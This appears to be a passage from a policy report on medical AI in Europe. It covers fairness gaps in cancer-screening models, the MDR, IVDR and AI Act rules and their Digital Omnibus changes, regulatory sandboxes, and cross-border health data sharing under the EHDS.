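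At a specificity of 90%, the Venkadesh21 model had a sensitivity of 69% for White participants and 39% for Black participants. The figure for Black participants is based on only 28 scans with cancer, of which the model flagged about 11. It would have flagged about 19 at the sensitivity it had for White participants. The 95% confidence intervals are 65% to 73% for White participants and 23% to 59% for Black participants, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

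Sybil performed better for women (AUROC 0.88) than for men (0.81). A shortage of male examples is unlikely to explain this, because men provided 58% of the test scans and the training scans came from the same trial. Gaur and colleagues found that differences in the clinical risk factors they had data on did not account for the gaps, and they conclude that the gaps may count as unfair bias.

The British mammography study is more reassuring. Kelly and colleagues, who include Google researchers, ran the program on stored images from 115,973 women screened by five NHS services in 2015 and 2016. The program's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures look low because the study counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after screening. The researchers saw no notable differences between the program and the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density or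 local deprivation.

Only 2,001 of the women had cancer, so some groups had very few cases. If the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer at the average rate, there were about 20 cases among them. The program's sensitivity for these women was 4.8 percentage points below the reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. A related study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had fewer than 300 cancers in 25 of its 29 subgroups. The program will also look fair in a comparison with radiologists if both miss more cancers in the same women.

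### Why fairness measures can conflict

Researchers have proposed several tests of whether a model is fair. "Equalised odds" requires the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in each group. "Predictive parity" requires a positive result to be equally likely to be correct in every group. Calibration requires predicted risks to match what happens in each group. All three seem reasonable, but a model usually can't meet the first two together when disease rates differ between groups.

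Suppose 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have a disease, and a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. It satisfies equalised odds. But 69% of its alarms are right for older patients and only 32% for younger ones, so it fails predictive parity. The rates depend on each other as follows:

False positive rate = sensitivity × d/(1 − d) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Here d is the disease rate and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct. The program could raise the younger patients' PPV to 69% at the same sensitivity only by cutting their false positive rate from 10% to about 2%. This would break equalised odds, because the older patients' rate would stay at 10%. Any program that detects some cases faces the same conflict, unless it never raises a false alarm.

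The choice therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. Equal sensitivity matters a great deal in cancer screening, where a missed tumour can be fatal. If an alarm leads straight to risky surgery, it matters more that each alarm is equally trustworthy.

Unequal results don't always mean the model is at fault. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk has the same reason to do so for an old patient as for a young one. If the model is well calibrated in both groups, a single threshold gives the right decisions for both, even though the group with more disease will get more alarms, including more false ones. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues more generally that even a model that is the best possible for every group will usually perform better for some than for others, because their data differ. A developer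 could also close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better, which would help neither group.

Such results are hard to judge. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It found 60% of cases in Black patients and 43% in White patients, but it also gave false alarms for 11% of unaffected Black patients and 6% of unaffected White patients. The model therefore favours Black patients if only missed cases matter, and White patients if only false alarms do. Its AUROC was almost the same for both groups, so it was about equally good at ranking patients within each. The accuracy figures imply that the condition was present in roughly 21% of the Black patients' images and 14% of the White patients', which may explain part of the difference in alarms.

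### What subgroup reports and local tests can fix

Reporting results by group would at least show buyers where a product is weak or untested. In Belgium, the National High Council for Persons with Disabilities wants to go further and require bias testing and central validation of medical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Using AI in healthcare exposes patients to risks, report warns* (2026). Standard reports leave out disability, for example. Walston and colleagues looked only for sex, age and ethnicity because studies report those most often.

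An AI model can perform poorly on groups of patients that the records don't identify. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 22,281 test images into 15 clusters, based on the model's predictions and on features of the images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age or ethnicity. The clusters reflected the angle of the X-ray, or the presence of tubes and pacemakers, more than demographics. Sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between two clusters of patients with such devices, and nothing in the records accounted for the difference.

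The comparison somewhat exaggerates the method's advantage. The model had classified almost all the images in the worst cluster as positive, so its specificity there was bound to be very low (it was 2%). Still, a hospital can use an algorithm like this to find the images its specialists should look at, and Bissoto and colleagues also used the clusters to reduce some of the gaps.

Local validation, in which a hospital tests a program on its own patients before relying on it, is good at catching problems that affect the whole site. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google program in the background at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. At first it would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers changed the threshold after about two weeks, and its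 recall rates in the following weeks were 6.7% and 10%.

However, changing the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms. It could help a group whose scores are consistently too low, but it couldn't close Sybil's gap between men and women, because the model is worse at telling ill men from healthy men. Closing that gap requires better data, better labels or a different model, which a hospital that bought the software usually can't supply.

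Small samples also limit checks for bias. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study comparing a tuberculosis program's sensitivity between men and women would need at least 139 infected patients of each sex, or about 2,800 people in total if 10% of those tested have the disease. By this standard, 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets may be too small. Few hospitals would have enough cases to study a minority group either. If a program found nine of a hospital's 12 cases in such a group, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%. Hospitals would have to pool their results to get a more precise estimate, and the pooled data would still contain any errors in the doctors' diagnoses.

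### Unequal access to medical AI

A program can be fair to everyone it examines and still widen the gap between them and the people it doesn't examine. In a hypothetical example, a city and a rural region each have 100 people with a certain cancer, but 80 of the city's patients get a scan and only 40 of the rural ones do. A program that finds 90% of the cancers it sees would find 72 in the city and 36 in the rural region. Giving rural patients as many scans as city patients would find 36 more cancers, while raising the program's sensitivity for rural patients to 100% would find only four more.

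Research from the United States shows that access also differs between ethnic groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* cites several studies in which patients from minorities were less likely to receive diagnostic imaging. Screening rules can also make access unequal. Gaur and colleagues cite evidence that American lung screening guidelines, which required a history equivalent to smoking a pack a day for 30 years, disadvantaged women and Black Americans, who were less likely to have smoked that much. Unequal access then leads to biased AI performance, because people who never get a scan don't appear in the training data.

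The academies also worry about differences between places, including the gap between rich and poor countries. The Spanish medical newspaper Redacción Médica said in the headline of its article on the report, *La IA sanitaria, capaz de crear "desiertos" de atención* (2026), that AI could create "deserts" of care and worsen inequalities between patients in Europe.

The evidence for unequal access is mostly indirect. New Kerala's *AI Transforms EU Healthcare* reports that 74% of EU countries in WHO/Europe's survey used AI in diagnostics, which leaves seven of the 27 that did not report doing so. That doesn't show that patients in those seven are worse off, particularly when so few products have proven benefits. High implementation costs and unclear reimbursement are a bigger obstacle for small hospitals than for large ones, and small hospitals also have fewer patients on whom to test a product.

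The opposite argument is that AI could help underserved places most, because they have the fewest specialists. *Health and wellbeing in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Parliament briefing (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), lists more accessible care among AI's potential benefits. The mammography research partly supports this. In London the program typically finished reading an examination 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading took about two days. Kelly and colleagues estimate that using the program as the second reader would cut total reading time by 32%.

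But the same change would send 60% more cases to arbitration, where a panel settles disagreements. Some services let radiographers do the ordinary readings but not the arbitration, so a region short of senior staff might gain less than the 32% suggests. It would still need scanners, and surgeons for the women whose cancers the program finds.

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult comes closer to a direct test, because its users were clinical officers rather than doctors. The language model's low price suggests that poorer countries could afford such tools, but the clinics already had electronic records, and patients' outcomes didn't clearly improve. Public chatbots are a riskier substitute where doctors are scarce, because they didn't help people choose the right course of action in the Oxford-led experiment.

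Newswav's *From diagnosis to data* quotes Hans Kluge, WHO's regional director for Europe, as saying that without clear strategies, legal safeguards and investment in AI literacy, "we risk deepening inequities rather than reducing them". That seems right on present evidence. AI is most likely to narrow the gap where a health service has the equipment and treatment capacity but lacks people to read the scans, and software alone will do little where a service lacks all three.

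### Ethics beyond the individual patient

Medical ethics usually starts with the individual patient, who should benefit from treatment, be protected from avoidable harm and be free to refuse. The report's third recommendation is that policymakers update ethical frameworks to also cover effects on society, the responsibilities of institutions, global impacts and long-term consequences, including those for future generations.

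Several of the problems above fall outside the older approach. No single patient consents to a region's dependence on one software company, and a doctor who uses a biased program may have had no part in choosing it, so the hospital needs duties of its own. Bias can also persist, because if a program misses disease in some group, the records will list those patients as healthy, and developers may train later models on those records.

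The recommendation doesn't specify which ethical frameworks need updating, or what a hospital should do when a tool helps its own patients but harms people elsewhere.

Patients benefit from a scan-reading program, but people in other countries and later generations bear part of the harm from the emissions its energy use causes. David Ríos Insua, the mathematician in the working group, told Europa Press that energy consumption is his main environmental concern because new data centres are building their own power stations. His academy, Spain's Royal Academy of Sciences, has called for "green" algorithms that save electricity by shifting work between servers and adjusting cooling, according to El Cronista.

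Repubblica (2025) reported a forecast by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels that electricity demand from data centres in Europe could rise by up to 160% by 2030, to 287 terawatt-hours a year. That would be more than Spain used in 2022, and it implies a starting level of about 110 terawatt-hours. The forecast covers all uses of data centres, and healthcare is only one of them.

Little research has measured that part. *Environmental impacts of artificial intelligence in health care* began with 735 studies and found 77 that dealt with an environmental concern about a health technology or a medical use of AI. Most of these covered ways to reduce the energy use of a particular device, such as a sensor.

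On a rough calculation, reading scans with AI is unlikely to be a large part of the problem. Suppose each reading used 100 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for ten hours. Ten million readings a year would then use one gigawatt-hour, less than 0.0005% of the 2030 forecast. This leaves out the energy needed to train the model, and language models that draft notes for every consultation would run far more often. Health services could get real figures by requiring suppliers to state how much electricity their products use per scan or consultation, which would fit the academies' call for openness about AI's environmental footprint.

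## EU safety law for medical AI and testing in regulatory sandboxes

A hospital can ask a supplier how well its program works on women or with an older scanner, but the supplier doesn't have to answer unless a contract or a law requires it. In the EU, most of the legal duties come from the two device regulations, the MDR and the IVDR. The AI Act is due to add more in 2028, unless the EU's legislators exempt medical devices first. The academies want these laws made consistent, but how to do that is already in dispute.

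### From intended purpose to CE mark

Suppose a company develops software that marks possible cancer in digital images of prostate tissue. Whether EU medical device law applies depends on the software's "intended purpose", the use the company describes on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. The law applies if the company offers the software to help pathologists diagnose cancer, but wouldn't apply if it sold the same image-recognition code for sorting holiday photographs.

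The software comes under the IVDR because it analyses samples taken from the body, while programs that read mammograms or CT scans fall under the MDR. Both regulations sort products by risk, but on different scales. The IVDR runs from class A, the lowest, to class D, and puts software for diagnosing cancer in class C. The MDR has classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and it moves up to IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm.

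The company must then collect evidence that the feature the software looks for has a known connection with the disease, that the software detects this feature reliably, and that its results match patients' actual condition. Evidence on the last point includes measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value.

These requirements cover roughly the two lowest of the five levels of evidence, accuracy on stored data and accuracy on new patients. The company doesn't have to show that pathologists make better decisions with the software, that patients live longer or that the product is worth its price. The MDR requires a clinical benefit, but a positive effect on diagnosis qualifies, so makers of scan-reading software can often rely on accuracy too. The academies' test of added value is therefore much harder to pass than the test for a CE mark.

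A class C product also needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices before sale. The notified body audits the company's quality management and examines the product's technical file. If the company makes several similar class C products, the notified body may examine the file of only one representative product. Once the company has the certificate, which lasts up to five years, it signs a declaration that the product meets the rules, adds the CE mark and can sell the software throughout the EU. No EU agency approves the software, unlike new cancer drugs, which the European Medicines Agency assesses.

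Some products have a CE mark even though no notified body has ever certified them. Under the law that preceded the IVDR, manufacturers could certify most tests themselves. The EU has since extended the transition to the current device rules several times to deal with shortages, according to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). A class C test that was already on sale in May 2022 can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if its maker applied to a notified body in time and hasn't changed it significantly. A hospital that wants to buy pathology software should therefore ask which rules the software's CE mark is based on.

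### When the AI Act treats a medical product as high-risk

The AI Act classifies individual AI systems, not the health sector. Medical products mostly enter its high-risk category through Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it is sold.

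The MDR and the IVDR are both on the list, so the answer usually depends on the device class:

| Software | Status under device law | Notified body needed? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks likely cancer in tissue images | IVDR class C | Yes | Yes |
| Marks suspicious areas on mammograms | MDR class IIa or higher | Yes | Yes |
| Calculates fertile days for couples who want to conceive | MDR class I | No | No |
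| Books appointments | Not a device | No | No |
| General chatbot with no stated medical use | Not a device | No | No |

A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, decides who is eligible for public healthcare, or sets prices for health insurance. High-risk systems and medical devices therefore overlap only partly.

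High-risk status adds duties for the pathology company. The company must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical documentation, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also design the software to log its own operation and allow human oversight. The hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

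Much of this overlaps with device law, which already requires risk management, quality management and a technical file. The rules on data add more. Providers must examine their training and test data for gaps and for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system works for the specific groups it is meant for. Published studies of commercial products rarely report this, so the rule could give hospitals information they now lack, although the words "where appropriate" give companies some room to leave this out.

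### Medical uses that fall outside

The biggest gap concerns general chatbots. A company that offers a chatbot for writing, coding and conversation hasn't given it a medical purpose, even if many users ask about chest pain, so device law and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply. The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models and requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, but neither provision requires a test of the quality of medical advice. The three models in the Oxford-led experiment were general-purpose models.

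A general-purpose AI model can be part of a regulated medical product. A company that sold AI Consult, the GPT-4o tool from the Kenyan trial, in the EU would almost certainly need to certify it as a medical device. A doctor who pasted a patient's notes into a public chatbot might get the same advice, but no notified body would have assessed the chatbot.

This is hard to fix through classification, because if every product that people use for medical questions counted as a device, search engines and encyclopaedias would need certificates too. Advertising also counts, though, so a company that promotes a chatbot as a way to find out what is wrong with you has given it a medical purpose, and a disclaimer alone doesn't change that.

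A program that writes consultation notes is an office tool if it only transcribes speech, but it is probably a medical device if it also suggests a diagnosis. A developer could add that feature in a routine update. Software that a hospital builds for its own patients is exempt from certification under device law if it meets certain conditions. Because no notified body has to assess this software, it doesn't seem to meet the second condition of Article 6(1).

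### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties for medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force in July 2026, delayed them by a year. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III start earlier, on 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to trouble with technical standards, the detailed documents companies follow to show they comply with a law.

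High-risk systems already on sale when their duties begin will generally have to comply only if their makers later modify them substantially. A company that launches its pathology software in July 2028 and makes no such changes could therefore avoid the new duties for some time. This gives companies a reason to launch early and to put off major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

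Section A of Annex I lists the laws covering products that must meet the high-risk requirements directly. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where far fewer of the Act's duties apply, but left medical devices in Section A. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the device manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to "sustained pressure from Germany". The association had wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through the device regulations alone.

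The Commission can now limit the AI Act's duties where another law already contains equivalent rules on AI. As things stand, this will do little for medical devices, because the MDR and IVDR, which date from 2017, have no rules specific to AI. According to Orrick, the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the act clarifying how this will work. The duties begin the same day, so companies may have to prepare for requirements that the Commission then removes.

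The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. This change would benefit a feature that helps a scanner's operator plan the day's work, but not the pathology software, which is itself a device rather than a component of one.

A developer needs to know patients' ethnicity to check whether a program works equally well for different ethnic groups, but the GDPR treats ethnicity as especially sensitive data. The Omnibus also gives more developers a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. They must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would do, and they must protect any sensitive data they use and delete it promptly. The Omnibus doesn't require developers to carry out these checks.

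The Commission must also ask Europe's standards bodies for unified standards that cover the AI Act and the older product laws, so that a company could comply with both by following one set of documents. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets get simpler paperwork and priority access to regulatory sandboxes.

### The proposal to move medical devices to Section B

Medical devices could still be treated as machinery was, through a different law. In December 2025 the European Commission had proposed revising both device regulations in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023. The proposal followed an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current system (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026). Most of it does not concern AI, but one provision would move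 the MDR and the IVDR from Section A to Section B.

Section B already covers products such as cars and aircraft. An AI system in one of these can still be high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements don't apply to it directly. They have an effect only when the Commission writes them into the sector's own rules, and it has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it does so, which is weaker than having to copy them. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, concludes that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a very limited extent. For the pathology software, the move would mean the following:

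| | Section A (current law) | Section B (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | High-risk | High-risk |
| Source of the company's AI duties | The AI Act, from 2 August 2028 | Any AI rules that the Commission adds under the IVDR |
| Check before sale | Notified body applies the IVDR and the AI Act | Notified body applies the IVDR, with any added AI rules |
| Hospital's duties as deployer | The AI Act | None from the AI Act's high-risk rules |

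Supporters mainly want to end duplication. Hogan Lovells warns that complying with two laws would complicate regulation and delay products' market access. According to E-HEALTH-COM (2026), the German industry association ZVEI backs the move because the MDR would then describe the whole assessment procedure, which should prevent contradictions between the two laws.

The AI Act and EU medical device law overlap, but the duplication is limited. The AI Act already lets a company keep one technical file and one quality system for both laws, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so the company wouldn't need two certificates from two organisations. It would still have to satisfy two sets of rules that use different terms. For example, each law has its own test of when an update changes a product so much that it needs a new assessment. A developer that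 updates its software often would have to apply both tests each time.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that a single procedure needn't weaken protection. It supports Parliament's position in the Omnibus negotiations, under which notified bodies would check the AI requirements within the device assessment. Human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging would "remain intact". This is a reasonable aim, but a move to Section B would achieve it only if equivalent safeguards were added to the device rules.

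The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, objects on this point. It wants the change to Annex I to wait until replacement rules on AI are in force, because patients would otherwise lose protection in the meantime. This condition would still allow a single set of rules, so it is compatible with much of what MedTech Europe says it wants.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, is more critical of the reform as a whole and warns that exemptions from the AI Act, combined with fewer independent checks, could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from these checks, just as MedTech Europe's members would save money if fewer checks were required. The doctors' association's objection is more persuasive because it has less of a commercial stake in the result.

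Hospitals' duties under the AI Act could be the hardest part to replace, because device law mainly regulates the companies that make, import and distribute products and covers the organisations that use them much less. New rules for manufacturers could reproduce the Act's requirements on data and logging fairly easily. But they would be an odd place to set out who in a hospital should supervise a program, so hospitals' duties might disappear unless national governments stepped in.

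The timing of the revision is also a problem. If it takes effect before August 2028 without replacement rules, the AI Act's main requirements will never have applied to medical devices. If it takes effect later, companies will have to prepare for the AI Act and then switch to another system. An expert quoted by Medical Device Network welcomes the idea of combining the requirements but expects a "disorderly transition".

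There is little evidence on costs and benefits. The Council's progress report states that the proposal came with an analysis of cost savings, but that an impact assessment was considered unnecessary because the key features of device law would stay the same. That reasoning is sound for many of the changes to paperwork but less convincing for AI, because the proposal would exempt a whole category of products from most of another law.

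### Where Parliament and the Council stand

On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted by a large majority to move both device regulations to Section B as part of the Omnibus, according to Medical Device Network. The Council, which represents the national governments, disagreed, and its position prevailed in the deal of 7 May. Parliament approved the deal in mid-June, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes it as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The law firm Taylor Wessing had already predicted that the revision of the device regulations would become the main way to resolve the overlap.

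The governments' resistance doesn't seem to be firm. The Council's progress report of 5 June records that several delegations supported a single framework for AI devices and a limited role for the AI Act. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for devices, which might address the German doctors' objection. The delegations had not yet agreed how much of the EU's cybersecurity law the device rules should include, and several were wary of the combined effect of the proposed simplifications. The Council had no common negotiating position at that point.

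Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the revision on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband complained the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and repeated its warning about exemptions from the AI Act. This suggests that the committee kept the exemption in some form. Medical devices remain in Section A for now, because the full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then agree a text with the Council.

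### The academies' position on regulation and innovation

The academies call for consistent laws but don't say which section of Annex I should cover medical devices. Legislators could make the laws consistent by moving devices to Section B and adding AI rules to the MDR and IVDR, or by leaving devices in Section A and relying on unified standards and the Commission's new power to remove duplicate duties. The academies' call is therefore compatible with both sides' positions.

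The choice over Section B is similar to the question of how to balance regulation and innovation, which Martí-Bonmatí says divided the working group most. Supporters of Section B worry more about rules that delay useful tools, while its critics worry more about losing safeguards. That division gave the group good reason to ask for consistency without specifying the legal method.

The academies' other recommendations suggest some conditions for such a move. In Recommendation 2, they ask for guidelines on bias and on performance with new patients, so dropping the AI Act's data rules without replacing them would conflict with it. In Recommendation 10, they ask policymakers to settle who is accountable, which would be harder if hospitals lost their duties as deployers. A move that preserved the data rules and these duties would be compatible with the report.

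Neither outcome would meet the academies' first request, which is compulsory evaluation of added value. The AI Act's requirements concern how a company builds and documents a system, and device law concerns mainly safety and performance. A company could comply with both and still not know whether its pathology software helps patients more than a second pathologist would. To make that evaluation compulsory, the EU would have to raise the standard of evidence in device law, or health services would have to demand evidence of added value before they pay.

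### How a regulatory sandbox works

The working group proposes testing AI in sandboxes before wider use, which is one way to ease the conflict between regulation and innovation. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox at national level, alone or jointly with other countries. The deadline has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

Suppose the pathology company's software works well with images from one make of slide scanner, but the company doesn't know how much testing it needs before it can sell to hospitals that use another. It would first apply to the national authority to join a sandbox. If the authority accepts the application, they agree a plan setting out the aims, methods, conditions and length of the test. Small companies and start-ups can normally take part free of charge.

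The company then runs the test while the authority supervises it and advises on the rules. Data protection authorities also take part if the test involves personal data. Under strict conditions, a company in a sandbox may reuse personal data collected for another purpose, and the permitted aims include detecting and diagnosing disease. The company has to keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards. The authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

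At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. The company can show the report to its notified body, which should take it into account and may therefore work faster. The report isn't a certificate, so the software still needs a CE mark before the company can sell it.

A company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's advice in good faith won't face administrative fines for breaking the AI Act during the test. It remains liable for any harm it causes, and patients keep their legal rights. The sandbox mainly helps the company understand the rules.

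A sandbox is well suited to testing practical matters, such as whether pathologists understand the instructions or whether the software can handle a hospital's image format, but it is less suited to proving benefit. If the company tests its software on tissue from 100 patients with cancer and it finds 90 of the cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. If governments treated an exit report as proof that a product works, they would be accepting much weaker evidence than a trial like MASAI provides.

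A national sandbox can also probably handle only a few medical products at once, because each test takes up the time of regulators who understand both AI and medicine. The companies that take part gain early access to the regulator, while their competitors have to work out the rules alone. Authorities could reduce this unfairness by publishing what they learn in a form that other developers can use.

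The dispute over Annex I also affects access to sandboxes. Section B products can use the AI Act's sandboxes only to the extent that their sector's own law has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements. Moving medical devices to Section B could therefore exclude them from these sandboxes for a time. The Commission's proposal would address this by adding national and EU-level sandboxes to the device regulations. These might suit medical software better because device authorities would be in charge, but countries might then have to staff two kinds of sandbox.

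### Testing on patients outside a sandbox

Companies can also test unfinished products in ordinary hospitals under a procedure in the AI Act. The procedure at first covered only the uses listed in Annex III. According to Orrick, the Omnibus has since amended the rules on such tests. The company must submit a plan to the national authority and obtain informed consent from the people involved. It may then test for up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

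That last condition is serious in medicine because some treatments, such as removing a prostate, can't be reversed. A pathologist can still disregard a mark on an image, so a test of the pathology software would need a specialist to confirm each diagnosis before treatment.

Device law has its own rules for studies on patients, which apply whether or not the company uses a sandbox and depend on how the results are used. If the software runs in the background on leftover tissue samples and nobody treating the patients sees its output, the requirements are relatively light. The London test of Google's mammography program was of this kind. If the results will influence treatment, the company normally needs authorisation for a formal study. It makes sense to do the background test first, since it can reveal a badly chosen threshold without putting anyone at risk.

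The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, launched a sandbox specifically for medical AI, the AI Airlock, in 2024 and finished its pilot phase in 2025. The products tested included a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report, a language model from Automedica that answers questions from clinical guidelines, and a system from Newton's Tree that monitors other AI programs for changes in performance. Each raised a problem that device rules written for physical products don't handle well, such as how to detect invented statements in a model's text.

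The MHRA worked with the companies and health service specialists to devise tests for these problems. Taking part didn't count as product approval, and the pilot had too few products to show whether sandboxes bring better software to patients sooner. It is more useful as a model of how to choose candidates. The MHRA picked products that raised questions many other developers face, so that the answers would help them too. EU countries setting up their own sandboxes by August 2027 could do the same, for instance by starting with software that changes after it goes on sale.

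## Sharing health data across borders

The academies' sixth recommendation is about access to health data from other countries. For example, a company that has tested its pathology software in one country's sandbox still knows little about how well it works elsewhere. To find out, it needs tissue images from hospitals abroad, which treat different patients and use different slide scanners.

The recommendation is only that policymakers reward cross-border sharing. EASAC is more forceful in its third call to policymakers, saying that the EU "must" harmonise standards. But that call covers only the exchange of anonymised data, which would exclude much of the data AI developers use.

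Some health data are already shared across borders. EUCAIM, the project whose scientific director is Martí-Bonmatí, links more than 100 datasets and holds over 60 million cancer images, according to the European Science-Media Hub. The images come from about 150,000 patients, or about 400 images each, because a single CT scan consists of many slices. The number of patients is therefore a better guide to how varied the data are than the number of images. The data cover close to 20 types of cancer, with an average of roughly 7,500 patients per type.

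### Why removing names is not enough

A hospital pseudonymises its records by replacing each name with a code and keeping the key somewhere else. Researchers can then follow the same patient from scan to biopsy to outcome. Whoever has the key can still identify the patient, so the GDPR continues to apply. It stops applying only when the data are anonymised, meaning that nobody can reasonably trace them back to a person.

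Suppose a hospital deletes the names from its records but leaves each patient's age, postcode and diagnosis. If 5,000 people live in a postcode area and their ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, about 60 of them are 34. The EU counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000. A disease at that limit would affect 0.03 of those 60 people on average. So if a 34-year-old from that area appears in the records with the disease, she is almost certainly the only one. A neighbour who knows about her illness can find her entry and read everything else in it.

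| Details in the record | People who match | Expected patients if 1 in 2,000 has the disease | Expected patients if 1 in 100,000 has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 34, postcode area of 5,000 people | about 60 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| Aged 30–39, region of 500,000 people | about 60,000 | about 30 | 0.6 |

A hospital can hide a patient in a group of about 30 by giving only her age group and region. If her disease affects one person in 100,000, she would probably still be the only match. Vaguer records are also less useful, because researchers can't check whether a program works worse at a certain age or in poor neighbourhoods.

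*Artificiële intelligentie en gezondheidszorg* (2026), a position paper from Belgium's National High Council for Persons with Disabilities (NHRPH), warns that anonymity isn't guaranteed for people with rare diseases. So few people have any given rare disease that they are easier to identify. Scans are also hard to anonymise, since a head scan contains the outline of the patient's face. In *Óscar Pastor (UPV-VRAIN)* (2026), an interview about a European cancer data project called UNICA, Pastor also says that anonymising medical images is not enough.

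Taken literally, the academies' call for anonymised data would cover statistics and some images but leave out many of the linked records that developers need to train models to predict who will fall ill.

### A research request under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation goes further than that call, because it also lets researchers use pseudonymised records under supervision. The Dutch health minister sets out its two main parts in a letter to the senate (Eerste Kamer), *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026). Primary use means using a patient's data to treat that patient, for example when a Dutch tourist falls ill in Spain. Secondary use means reusing data for research, innovation and policy.

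Suppose a Portuguese university wants to test a lung cancer program on CT scans from Finland. It finds suitable scans in a public catalogue and applies to a health data access body, the national authority that decides on such requests. The application must state why the university wants the data, which data it needs and how it will protect them. The university must also explain why anonymised data won't do. In this case, the researchers need to link each scan to later records to see which patients turned out to have cancer.

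The regulation lists the purposes for which health data may be used, including health research and the training and testing of medical AI. Companies can also apply to use the data. The regulation bans using it for advertising or for decisions about someone's job, insurance or loan.

The access body normally has three months to decide and can extend this by three more. If it agrees, it issues a permit stating which data the researchers may use, for what purpose and for how long. The Finnish hospitals then have up to three months to hand over the scans, and the access body has another two months to make them available. The university could wait eight months even without extensions.

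The researchers log in to a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where they can run their program on the scans but can't download anyone's records. They may take out only results without personal data, such as the program's overall sensitivity. They couldn't take out a table showing that the program missed a tumour in the only 34-year-old woman from a certain town, because it could identify her.

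A trained model is harder to check for patient data than a table. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a file of several million numbers may contain information about individual patients that an official couldn't find by reading it.

Finnish patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. However, an opt-out only affects permits issued after it, and governments can pass laws that let public bodies use opted-out records for certain important purposes.

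### When the rules start to apply

The university can't use this procedure yet. The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, but that only began a transition period. Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force* gives four further dates:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | General date of application, though most of the practical duties come later |
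| 26 March 2029 | Exchange of patient summaries and prescriptions for treatment, and most rules on secondary use |
| 26 March 2031 | Exchange of images, test results and hospital discharge reports for treatment, and secondary use of further types of data, such as genetic data |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network for secondary use |

The NHRPH gives 2034 as the date for links with countries outside the EU, but the date in the regulation is 2035. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but did not change the regulation's timetable.

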